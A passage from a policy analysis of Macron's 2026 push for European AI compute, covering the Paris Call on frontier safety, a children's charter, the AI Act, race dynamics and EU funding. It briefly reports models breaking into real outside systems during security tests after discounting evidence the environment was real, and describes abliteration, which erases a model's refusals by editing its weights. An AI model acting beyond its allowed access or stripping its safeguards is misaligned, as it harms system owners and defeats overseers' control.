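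A gigawatt is too small to match the leading American developers at training, but large enough to support a serious European supplier. A sensible division would put about 200 megawatts on one site for training and the rest on smaller sites that serve customers. The training site could train a model of Grok 4's size in about a month. The other 800 megawatts could serve about 800,000 heavy users, but European developers would have to win them from American companies that already supply most of the market.

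## Safety and regulation in Macron's case for speed

On 9 November 2026, four days before he asked EU leaders to decide faster, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on the dangers of frontier models. A charter on AI and children followed the next day at the Paris Peace Forum. Macron considers these efforts compatible with his demand for compute because he thinks AI will spread properly only where people trust it.

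### The Paris Call on frontier models

About 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers joined the meeting in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to building a common framework for testing frontier models, meeting safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to keep the ability to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

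Macron's description of the commitment on 15 November, as Njeh reported it, was firmer than the text. It also went beyond the EU's AI Act in places, though only the act carries penalties.

| Subject | Macron's description | Text of 9 November | AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common verification standards | A common framework, still to be set up | Developers must test with standardised, up-to-date methods |
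| Independent audits | Before release | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | A code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Results | Public and shared with all states | Publication of non-sensitive findings | Developers report to the Commission |
| Major incidents | Common protocols | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Developers must report serious incidents |
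| Penalties | None mentioned | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Paris Call has no deadlines or inspectors either, so it is not legally binding. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signed the Paris Call. Its strictest requirements apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The gigawatt of computing capacity Macron wants could perform that many operations in under three hours.

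Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. It sets no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which every developer would hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had promised to set such limits for themselves. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign in Paris, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

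Accounts differ on who signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc counts six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. France, Finland and the Netherlands are the only EU members on both lists.

The promised shutdown mechanism would be least effective for Mistral's open-weight models, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. This permanence attracts banks, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model. The signatories also acknowledged the risk of abliteration, a technique that lets anyone with a model's parameters find the internal pattern behind its refusals and edit the parameters to erase it.

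### The charter on children

Macron told the newspaper Les Echos on 9 November that companies would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before children use them, according to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026). He said governments should ban any uses of AI that put children at risk. On 15 November he called the finished charter a world first and said it provided for this certification. Its signatories include France, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

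Much of the charter concerns research. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) has sections on common principles and independent research, and annexes on organising that research and reporting the results. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA : la « pré-certification » annoncée n'est pas dans la charte* (2026) reports that the word "certification" does not appear in the charter and that companies do their own tests before release, "where relevant". An AI system writes that entire newspaper, so the article alone would be weak evidence. But OpenAI, which signed the charter, also described principles and a research programme, without mentioning certification, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. La Télé's report the day before the signing described independent evaluations of systems already on the market.

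The research could still be useful, because some of the French figures rest on weak evidence. The Élysée stated that chatbots reduce cognitive faculties by around 55%. Le Courrier de France traced this figure to a study of 54 adults in Boston, which measured how information moved between regions of the brain while they wrote an essay. Another figure, that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI, came from 11 of the 107 young people an association questioned. Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results. OpenAI pledged $2 million to the research, less than an hour of its revenue at its late-2025 rate.

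Many governments support the general aim. In September, France, Spain, Kenya and Australia presented a roadmap backed by 26 states and eight UN bodies, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026). In November, dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

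Macron wants to use the AI Act to make certification compulsory in the EU. Ordinary chatbots are not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so lawmakers would probably have to amend the act. Adding chatbots to the list would not be enough, because the developers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance, much as companies do under the charter. Macron would also need a rule requiring an outside assessor, as EU law already does for many medical devices.

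### Regulation, innovation and the AI Act

Macron said on 15 November that he would never set regulation against innovation. He had come close to doing so in Toulouse in December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, when he warned that "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. The firms Macron most wants to help evidently thought some of the rules conflicted with innovation.

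They got part of what they wanted. On 19 November 2025, the day after France and Germany asked for a delay at their Berlin summit, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses. In May 2026, Parliament and ministers agreed on new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
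| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Some evidence supports Macron on frontier models. Mistral signed the code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties, and it closed its record €3 billion round the month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. One funding round in a boom is limited evidence, but the rules did not scare investors away.

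The delay to the high-risk rules is harder to reconcile with his argument. If companies and the public adopt AI only when they trust it, then protecting job applicants from bad software should speed up adoption, and Europe loses something by waiting another 16 months. The best defence of France's choice to wait is that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and rules that nobody knows how to follow raise companies' costs without increasing trust.

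Trust is also less necessary than Macron suggests. Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people will use a tool they distrust if it is free and saves them time. But both trust and use were higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, which fits Macron's view, though the survey does not show which causes the other.

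His argument works better for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which have to answer for their mistakes. These buyers may have heard of OpenAI but not of a small European developer, so an official standard helps the small developer more. But compliance also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If it cost each developer $4 million a year, that would be 1% of Mistral's annualised revenue in early 2026 and 0.02% of OpenAI's a few weeks earlier. A European developer therefore gains most from rules that are strict about results but cheap to document.

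### What Hinton and Costa said about risk

*‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning in Dublin about what would follow if people cannot control AI. According to the headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), published on the day of the meeting, he warned that AI would kill us in three years. The photo caption quotes him more mildly, as saying that these systems will become cleverer than people and that we really should worry. The headline is a poor guide to his views, since in December 2024 he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

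His policy advice is more useful to a government than his forecasts. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He has also said that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. A third of Macron's gigawatt would be about 330 megawatts, more than seven times the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Macron attached no such condition to the target in the remarks Njeh reported.

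After the meeting, Costa called for supervision and international cooperation, which require institutions that can inspect a model and act on what they find. The Commission's AI Office has that responsibility for the most capable models sold in Europe. Neither the Paris Call nor the Dublin meeting gave it new powers.

### Would a European competitor make the race more dangerous?

Hinton's warning leads to a serious objection to spending public money on a frontier developer:

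1. Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe if developers lose control of it or if someone misuses it.
2. Developers that fear losing to a rival spend less time on safety.
3. Another well-funded developer increases that pressure.
4. Macron's plan would create such a developer.
5. Europe should therefore spend the money in ways that do not add to the race.

Events in 2026 have made the danger harder to dismiss. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the environment was real.

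*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition affects safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its level of care is the chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.9, and a rival with a skill of 0.7 chooses care of 0.3, for a score of 0.4. The leader must keep its care below 0.5 to win, so the chance of disaster is more than 50%.

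In this example, a newcomer's effect depends on how close its skill is to the leader's. A newcomer with a skill of 0.3 changes nothing, because it scores only 0.3 even with no care. If the newcomer has a skill of 0.8 and chooses care of 0.3, it scores 0.5, and the leader must cut its care below 0.4.

By that measure, a European developer would add little pressure at first because it would start far behind the American leaders. But followers can surprise the leaders. When DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A European developer could have a similar effect by finding a cheaper method, especially if it published the resulting model.

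Macron's supporters reply that the countries and companies with the most advanced models will write the rules, and that Europe will have little say without models of its own. They argue that if Europe depends on American models, it will hesitate to enforce laws the US government dislikes. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Supporters also say a European supplier would make the loss of an American model less damaging, and that European officials would understand the technology better if they could work with people who build it.

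This reply is right about dependence but overstates the need for a frontier model. The EU wrote the AI Act without having one, and American companies comply with it to keep access to European customers. Europe also has bargaining power through ASML. Trump's threat concerned chips as well, and a European model that runs on Nvidia accelerators would still be exposed to it.

The reply also assumes that Europe would use its influence to make AI safer. A European champion could just as easily lobby for weaker rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models that Mistral and others build, and Mistral later supported the call to pause the act.

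If a gigawatt is enough to give Europe real influence at the frontier, it is probably also enough to intensify the AI race. If it is too small to affect the race, Europe's influence has to come mostly from its market and its place in the chip industry. The plan is easiest to defend as a way to serve European customers and keep essential services running, since neither aim requires beating OpenAI to a more powerful model.

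### The calls to pace development

Some of the pressure to slow down in 2026 came from inside the leading companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with backing from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to Axios.

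Amodei (2026) set out a plan for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and governments could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

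The Paris Call, which Amodei's company signed the same month, also includes outside evaluation and the ability to pause a model. The big difference is that developers control the shutdown mechanism under the Call, while Amodei's plan would let a government stop them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep rivals out. That risk is real for a company of Mistral's size if complying is expensive, but a law limited to the most capable models would first burden the companies that asked for it.

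Macron's demand for faster decisions is compatible with much of this, because he wants quicker funding and construction in Europe, whereas Amodei wants the most advanced developers to take more time between models. A slowdown by those developers would help a follower like Mistral only slightly, since Mistral would need far longer than 90 days to train one very large model on a fifth of Macron's gigawatt.

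The two aims would conflict if Europe treated a pause elsewhere as a chance to overtake, because other governments would then have less reason to hold their own companies back. France could reduce that risk by making public support for computing capacity conditional on measures that the Paris Call only encourages: testing models independently before release, reporting incidents promptly, and reserving a share of the machines for safety research. Governments could write these terms into funding contracts without waiting for another amendment to the AI Act.

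## Who would pay: the EU budget, a new equity fund and private investors

In Dublin, von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion. Twelve days later, on 25 November 2026, the Commission proposed a fund to buy shares in European technology companies. Part of the fund's money was meant to come from the EU's long-term budget, but the leaders failed to agree on that budget the following night.

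### The €500 billion estimate

Reports differ on what the €500 billion is for. Xinhua links it to technological sovereignty in general. *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA published by trend, describes it as the cost of making the EU competitive in AI, and gives computing power and European frontier models as examples. *Von der Leyen* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., presents it as investment in computing power alone.

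The €500 billion figure most likely refers to the whole push for technological sovereignty. At Macron's price of €50 billion a gigawatt, it would buy ten gigawatts of compute, while the seven gigafactories the Commission is planning need less than one gigawatt in total. HedgeCo Insights' *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, also links the figure to the wider push.

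Von der Leyen gave no period for the €500 billion in the remarks that Xinhua and APA reported, which makes the figure hard to judge. It would be €100 billion a year over five years, or €50 billion a year over ten. She expected the money to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, so the most natural assumption is the seven years that budget covers, 2028 to 2034. That gives about €71 billion a year, or 6% of the €1.2 trillion a year that Macron had called for in February.

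She also didn't say how much of it taxpayers would provide. Public bodies would need about €167 billion to cover a third, the share the Commission plans for the gigafactories, or about €71 billion to cover a seventh. Even the smaller sum is more than the Commission has proposed for all digital spending in the European Competitiveness Fund.

Several of the sums in this debate are similar in size but pay for different things:

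| Sum | Purpose | Period | Public money settled by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least €500 billion | Technological sovereignty, as von der Leyen estimated it | None given | None |
| €50 billion | Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies | Start planned by 2028 | None |
| About €50 billion | Macron's gigawatt of computing capacity | Five years | None announced |
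| €51.5 billion | Digital part of the proposed European Competitiveness Fund | 2028 to 2034 | None until the budget is agreed |
| About €30 billion | Seven AI gigafactories | First phase from the current budget, expansion from 2028 | €1 billion from the EU |

Adding these up would count some money more than once. If the equity fund bought €1 billion of new shares in Mistral, and Mistral spent the money on accelerators, the same €1 billion would count towards the equity fund, the gigawatt and the €500 billion.

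### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Commission attached the new fund to the Quantum Act, a draft law meant mainly to turn European research on quantum computers and sensors into products. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* says the draft "lays the groundwork" for the fund but does not give its size. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave reporters the €50 billion figure as a target. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) notes that the Commission had not set an official amount.

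AI companies could apply to the fund, although headlines such as Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) make it look like money for quantum computing. The Commission also lists chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology among the possible uses, according to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026). If the fund divided its money equally among AI, quantum and those three fields, AI would get €10 billion, a little more than three times what Mistral raised in September.

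This is almost certainly the technological sovereignty fund that Macron mentioned on 15 November. The Commission proposed it ten days later under nearly the same name, and HedgeCo Insights reports that Macron backed the €50 billion figure.

The fund is meant for investments too large for the EU's existing schemes. According to HedgeCo Insights, the European Innovation Council, which supports young technology companies, invests up to €30 million in a company, and the newer Scaleup Europe Fund invests up to €300 million. Even the larger amount would have covered only a tenth of Mistral's latest round. Virkkunen argued that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*).

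A €1 billion investment in new shares at Mistral's September valuation would buy about 4.5% of the company. That would pay for a lot of chips, but a shareholder with 4.5% can't normally stop a sale to an American buyer. To keep companies European, the fund would need to negotiate a veto over such sales or invest alongside other European shareholders who would vote with it. Other investors would pay less for shares in a company with a veto, because they may not be free to sell to the highest bidder.

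### Six private euros for each public one

The Commission expects the fund's money to come from EU programmes, member states, the European Investment Bank (EIB, the EU's public lender) and private investors. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes to attract six private euros for each public one and to start the fund by 2028. That ratio would mean about €7 billion of public money and €43 billion of private money.

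A public investor can attract private ones in two main ways. It can invest on the same terms, contributing mostly its research into the company and a sign that governments want the company to succeed, or it can agree to take the first losses. If the €50 billion fund lost a tenth of its value, on equal terms public investors would lose about €0.7 billion and private investors about €4.3 billion. If the public money took the first losses, public investors would lose the whole €5 billion, most of what they put in, and private investors would lose nothing.

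Private investors will find the second arrangement much more attractive, which would make the six-to-one target easier to reach, but it also gives them a reason to take risks with taxpayers' money. Taxpayers are safer if the EU invests on equal terms, but pension funds and insurers then have to believe that the companies are good investments on their own. If they do, it is less clear why they need the EU. The main reason would be that few private funds in Europe are large enough to lead an investment of a billion euros, so the EU would be supplying scale more than protection. How the fund shares losses and who picks the companies will therefore matter as much as its size.

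Too much public money can also inflate company valuations and reduce investors' returns. An investor who puts €500 million into a company worth €2 billion before the investment gets 20% of it. If a large public fund in a hurry to spend bids that valuation up to €3 billion, the same €500 million buys about 14%. If the company later sells for €4 billion, the investment makes €300 million at the lower valuation but only about €71 million at the higher one. Private funds that refuse to pay the higher price lose the deal. The EU can reduce this risk by letting the fund invest slowly, but Macron has asked for it to move quickly.

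The fund needs the European Parliament and the ministers to pass the Quantum Act, and it needs all 27 governments to agree on the long-term budget, which determines how much EU money it gets. So AI companies can't apply yet and don't know when they will be able to. A fund that starts in 2028 would also come too late to pay for most of the chips in the gigawatt of compute Macron called for.

### The funds that already exist

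The existing fund that Macron mentioned is probably the Scaleup Europe Fund, which von der Leyen announced in September 2025. At the time, the Commission planned the first investments for spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). They came about half a year late, in the autumn, starting with ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites. That delay is small compared with the gigafactories' delay.

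The new equity fund has €5 billion, enough for about 17 investments of the maximum size, and Stanciuc reports that the European Commission hopes to expand it to €25 billion. It legally belongs to the European Innovation Council's investment fund, but the Commission says its manager, EQT, can take decisions "independently and on market terms". Ministers therefore can't direct its money to a favourite company. The drawback is that EQT can be expected to turn down a company that would make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers but is unlikely to make a profit.

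The fund would have an unusually broad range of private investors for an EU scheme. ICTbusiness' *EC Partners with Private Investors to Establish Scaleup Europe Fund* lists as prospective founders Denmark's Novo Holdings, Sweden's Wallenberg Investments, Spain's CriteriaCaixa and APG, which manages money for the Dutch pension fund ABP. Private Equity Wire's *EQT to manage EU’s €5bn Scaleup Fund* adds the German insurer Allianz.

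The European Tech Champions Initiative is a fund of funds, meaning it invests in venture capital funds, which then choose the companies. The EIB and six member states launched it in 2023 with €3.75 billion. It aims to make European venture funds larger, so that a fund that backed a company early can still afford to invest again when the company needs €100 million. According to Stanciuc, the EIB Group counts 15 unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, among the companies backed by funds it has supported.

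Its successor has a target of €15 billion. On 9 November 2026, seven member states committed about €2 billion to it, and 14 financial institutions said they intended to put over €8 billion into growing European companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). The seven were Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. France was not among them, though it could still join later. Four days after these pledges, Macron asked Europe to invest more.

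The European Investment Bank's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026) gives a much larger number for the same effort. The bank hopes companies will eventually receive €80 billion, more than five times the successor fund's target, once other investors have added their own money at each stage. That is a reasonable way to describe an ambition, but the €2 billion is more relevant to a company looking for capital in 2027.

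### Why European savings seldom reach young companies

Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, money that specialist funds invest in young companies in return for shares. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the same share in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. By his figures, EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022 and American households €840 billion, so a shortage of savings does not explain the gap.

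Much of the difference arises because Europeans keep a large part of their savings in bank deposits. A bank has to be able to return deposits on demand, so it prefers to lend to borrowers with a steady income or a building the bank can seize. A young AI company usually has neither, and its most valuable asset may be a model that loses much of its value within a year.

Pensions are another part of the explanation. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, today's workers pay most of today's pensions through taxes and contributions, so the money never builds up into a fund that can invest. Pension assets were worth 32% of GDP in the EU in 2022 and 142% in the United States, according to Draghi. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden held 62% of the EU total. If EU pension assets matched the American share of GDP and 1% of the extra money went into venture capital, about €200 billion more would be available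 to young companies.

Moving to funded pensions would take decades, because one generation of workers would have to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own. That is too late for a company that needs chips by 2028. Governments can act much sooner by changing how existing funds and insurers invest.

An insurer that buys shares must set aside some of its own capital in case they fall. Under the standard EU formula, the starting point is about €49 million for each €100 million of unlisted shares and €39 million for shares listed in a rich country. The figure drops to €22 million for holdings that qualify as long-term. The rules protect people with life insurance from losses on risky investments such as venture capital. But an insurer that can't meet the conditions for the lower rate has a strong reason to buy government bonds instead.

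Returns in venture capital are also very uneven. A fund might put €10 million into each of ten companies and sell its shares after ten years. If six companies fail, three return exactly what the fund put in, and one returns ten times as much, the fund gets back €130 million on its €100 million. That is 2.7% a year before fees, about what a safe bond might pay. If the best company returns twenty times as much, the fund gets back €230 million, or 8.7% a year. The fund's return depends almost entirely on finding one very successful company and still owning a good part of it at the end.

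European funds are often too small to finance the much larger rounds that successful companies need. American investors supply the money instead, and the early European investors' share shrinks. The company may then list in New York, as Nebius did on Nasdaq, because more investors there understand technology. When successful companies leave, European funds look less profitable to pension funds that might invest in them.

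Small investments are also impractical for large institutions. ABP, the Dutch pension fund for government and education staff, has more than €500 billion to invest. A €5 million investment takes nearly as much work to check as one of €500 million and makes no difference to its pensions. A fund of funds or a €5 billion fund lets an institution make one large investment and leave the choice of companies to specialists.

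In September 2026 the Commission and the EIB Group launched a pact to encourage pension funds, banks and insurers to invest this way (The Brussels Times, *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups*, 2026). The pact can help investors find good companies, but it is voluntary, and it should be, because pension trustees have to act in the interest of the people whose pensions they manage. A retired Dutch teacher has little reason to accept a smaller pension so that a French developer can buy AI chips.

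### The record of earlier EU programmes

Gupta argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and usually misses them when it relies on private money. His examples don't all fail in the same way. He expects the new equity fund to start later and be smaller than the Commission has announced.

In 2018 the Commission promised to raise EU spending on AI to about €1 billion a year from 2021. It also set targets for combined public and private investment of €20 billion over the three years to 2020 and €20 billion a year after that. Actual investment in 2019 was between €7.9 billion and €9 billion, above the average of €6.7 billion a year needed to meet the first target. Gupta's unfavourable comparison with the annual €20 billion is unfair because that target applied only after 2020.

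The plan did much worse at its real purpose, keeping up with other countries. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found in 2024 that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. Europe's investment grew, but US investment grew much faster. Any target set in euros, including Macron's €50 billion, could likewise be met while the gap widens.

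The Chips Act is a better example of the same problem. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. It later forecast a share of only 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022, and the auditors called reaching the target "very unlikely". The EU directly managed only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion the act was supposed to mobilise. National governments and companies controlled the rest, and in 2025 Intel abandoned its plan for a factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised almost €9.9 billion.

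But the Commission credits the act with €80 billion of investment, which is close to the original sum. If that count is right, most of the private money arrived but barely changed Europe's position, because Asian and American companies were building too. So raising €50 billion for the equity fund wouldn't prove much by itself. A better measure would be whether European AI companies win more customers or become harder to cut off from what they need.

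The Juncker Plan, named after the Commission president of the time, is an important counterexample. Under the plan, the EU began in 2015 to guarantee part of the EIB's losses. It aimed to mobilise €315 billion over three years and later €500 billion by the end of 2020, and by the EIB's count it passed both targets. The Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the count was too generous in places, partly because some projects would have gone ahead anyway. Even so, private investors clearly will join an EU scheme if it offers something they want. But the plan mostly supported loans, and it is easier to persuade a bank to lend to a wind farm than a pension fund to buy shares in an AI developer.

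The Scaleup Europe Fund has already attracted private money and made investments, and institutions intend to invest over €8 billion more in growing companies. This is encouraging, but the new fund would need about €43 billion from private investors, more than five times that amount. Mistral's September round, which the Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead, is weak evidence that EU money attracts private investment, because Samsung and other private investors were eager to invest and might have done so without the EU's help. The fund would show its value better by leading a round that a good company couldn't otherwise complete.

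Gupta's rule fits the EU's public supercomputers, which the EU bought directly and which are now running, but it fits batteries less well. European battery manufacturing capacity grew about two hundredfold, mostly in factories owned by Asian companies. That growth meets the goal of making batteries in Europe but does much less for sovereignty. AI data centres could easily end up the same, built in Europe but mostly owned by foreign companies.

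A sensible EU strategy would therefore take shares in AI companies and buy compute outright. Shares suit a developer whose value may grow tenfold, because taxpayers gain if it does. Compute has a market price, and the EU can sign contracts under which it pays only when the machines work, as in the gigafactory tender.

### The European Council of 26 and 27 November

National leaders met on 26 November, the day after the Commission proposed the equity fund, and failed to agree on the 2028 to 2034 budget that night. Gupta reported that António Costa then cancelled the second day of talks. Without a deal on the whole budget, the leaders could not settle the Competitiveness Fund or the EU's contribution to the new equity fund.

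EU leaders normally fail at their first serious attempt to agree on a long-term budget. They failed in November 2012 and agreed in February 2013. They failed again in February 2020 and reached a deal that July, after more than four days of talks. A similar delay this time would lead to an agreement between February and late April 2027, well before spending has to begin.

The delay is a problem for Macron, though, because France elects a new president in April 2027 and he cannot run for a third consecutive term. If the talks last beyond the spring, his successor will negotiate for France and may be less interested in a European AI strategy.

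Some governments want to spend less, but on 25 November some members of the Parliament warned Costa that they would not approve the budget unless it was larger, Euronews reported. Any deal has to satisfy both these members and the most reluctant of the 27 governments. Programmes without long-established recipients are easy to cut, and AI companies that might receive money in future lobby less effectively than farmers who already receive it. Earlier in the year the Cypriot presidency suggested cutting the Competitiveness Fund by 4%, or about €9 billion, which is more than the whole public contribution the equity fund needs.

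If the governments never agreed, the 2027 spending limits would continue under the EU treaty. That would protect existing priorities more than new ones, because the Competitiveness Fund still needs its own law before it can spend anything.

### Who wants what from the budget

France wants a large Competitiveness Fund that favours European suppliers. It is also the largest recipient of EU farm payments, which French governments defend strongly. France receives about €9 billion a year in these payments, more than the €7.4 billion a year the Commission proposes for digital projects in all 27 countries. To get more for technology without giving up much for farming, France needs a bigger EU budget or joint borrowing, but its public finances make a larger national contribution difficult.

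Germany pays more into the EU budget than any other country and gets much less back. Its government agrees that the EU should spend a larger share on competitiveness, but when the Commission proposed its budget in July 2025, Germany rejected such a large overall increase while governments were trying to reduce their own deficits. Germany thinks the money for AI should come from older programmes. That position is coherent, but it would require other countries to give up money they count on.

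The Dutch government also called the proposed budget too large, and Dutch governments have generally opposed joint borrowing to pay for grants. Rob Jetten has nonetheless partnered with Macron, and an equity fund with mostly private money suits the Netherlands much better than new EU debt. The fund would need a fairly small public contribution, taxpayers would own a stake in return, and large Dutch pension funds are among the few European institutions that could invest billions.

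Poland has the most to lose if the EU simply moves money to technology. The Commission's proposal combines most farm and regional spending in national plans, and Poland's would be the largest, at about €123 billion. Poland would know in advance roughly how much it would receive from its plan, but it would have to compete for money from the Competitiveness Fund, and competitions tend to favour countries that already have strong companies and laboratories. Poland received little more than 1% of the money from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, although it has over 8% of the EU's population. So Poland and countries in a similar position want to protect regional funds and spread technology money more widely.

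Spreading the money among EU countries would make a deal easier to reach but less useful for frontier AI, because it would split up training sites and large funding rounds. Dividing €10 billion in proportion to population would give Poland about €0.8 billion and Estonia about €30 million. The EU could compensate smaller countries in other ways, such as guaranteeing their universities and companies time on machines elsewhere.

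Joint borrowing would let the EU spend more on technology now without immediate cuts elsewhere, but member states would have to repay the debt with interest. If the EU borrowed €100 billion at 3% and repaid it in equal annual instalments over 30 years, it would pay about €5.1 billion a year, or €153 billion in total. Germany, which supplies a little under a quarter of national contributions, would pay about €1.2 billion of that each year.

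France argues that a technology industry would benefit Europe for decades, so future taxpayers should share the cost, and that a larger market in EU bonds would be useful in itself. France also benefits more directly, because borrowing through the EU costs it less than borrowing alone. In the second half of 2025 it paid slightly higher interest than the EU did. Germany paid less than both, so borrowing through the EU is more expensive for Germany than borrowing alone.

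Germany can also argue that the last round of joint borrowing isn't paid off. The Commission has proposed setting aside about €24 billion a year from 2028 to repay the debt from the pandemic recovery fund, including interest. That is over three times the planned digital spending. New debt would also leave less room in later budgets.

Whether long-term borrowing makes sense also depends on what it pays for. If a 30-year bond paid for accelerators, taxpayers would still be repaying it 25 years after the chips were scrapped. Grid connections and power lines suit long-term debt much better. Company shares fall in between, since they can last as long as the company does but may become worthless.

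The EU already has a compromise of this kind in defence. Under SAFE, a €150 billion programme that ministers approved in 2025, the EU borrows money and lends it to member states, which each repay their own loans. Poland received the largest allocation, €43.7 billion, and France received €16.2 billion. Germany did not ask for any because it can borrow more cheaply by itself. Germany and the Netherlands would find a similar programme for AI infrastructure easier to accept than shared repayment. France would borrow slightly more cheaply but would still have to repay its loans itself.

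## The Paris summit of 2 December 2026: industry, a joint laboratory and European customers

The European Commission planned an event in Brussels on 17 November 2026 where, according to its *Apply AI Summit*, 900 people would see European AI models at work in healthcare, mobility and public services. The next day the press took up a pessimistic open letter, which The54 had dated 15 October. Its 59 signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of ElevenLabs, which makes speech software, and Lovable, which makes a tool for building software from a written description.

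### What the technology leaders asked for

The tech leaders wanted a dedicated AI budget for 2028 to 2034 and a "28th regime", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*. Under the Commission's proposal, AI shares €51.5 billion with every other digital project, so governments could approve the money and later see little of it go to AI. Reserving a fifth would guarantee AI about €10.3 billion, or €1.5 billion a year. But the EU could not easily move that money elsewhere if, for example, the first gigafactories stood half empty.

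The 28th regime is a set of company rules that a start-up could choose instead of any of the 27 national ones. A Dutch pension fund could use the same contracts to buy shares in a Polish or Portuguese company. This would make capital easier to raise at almost no public cost. But tax and employment law would mostly stay national, so a company with staff in five countries would still need advice in each.

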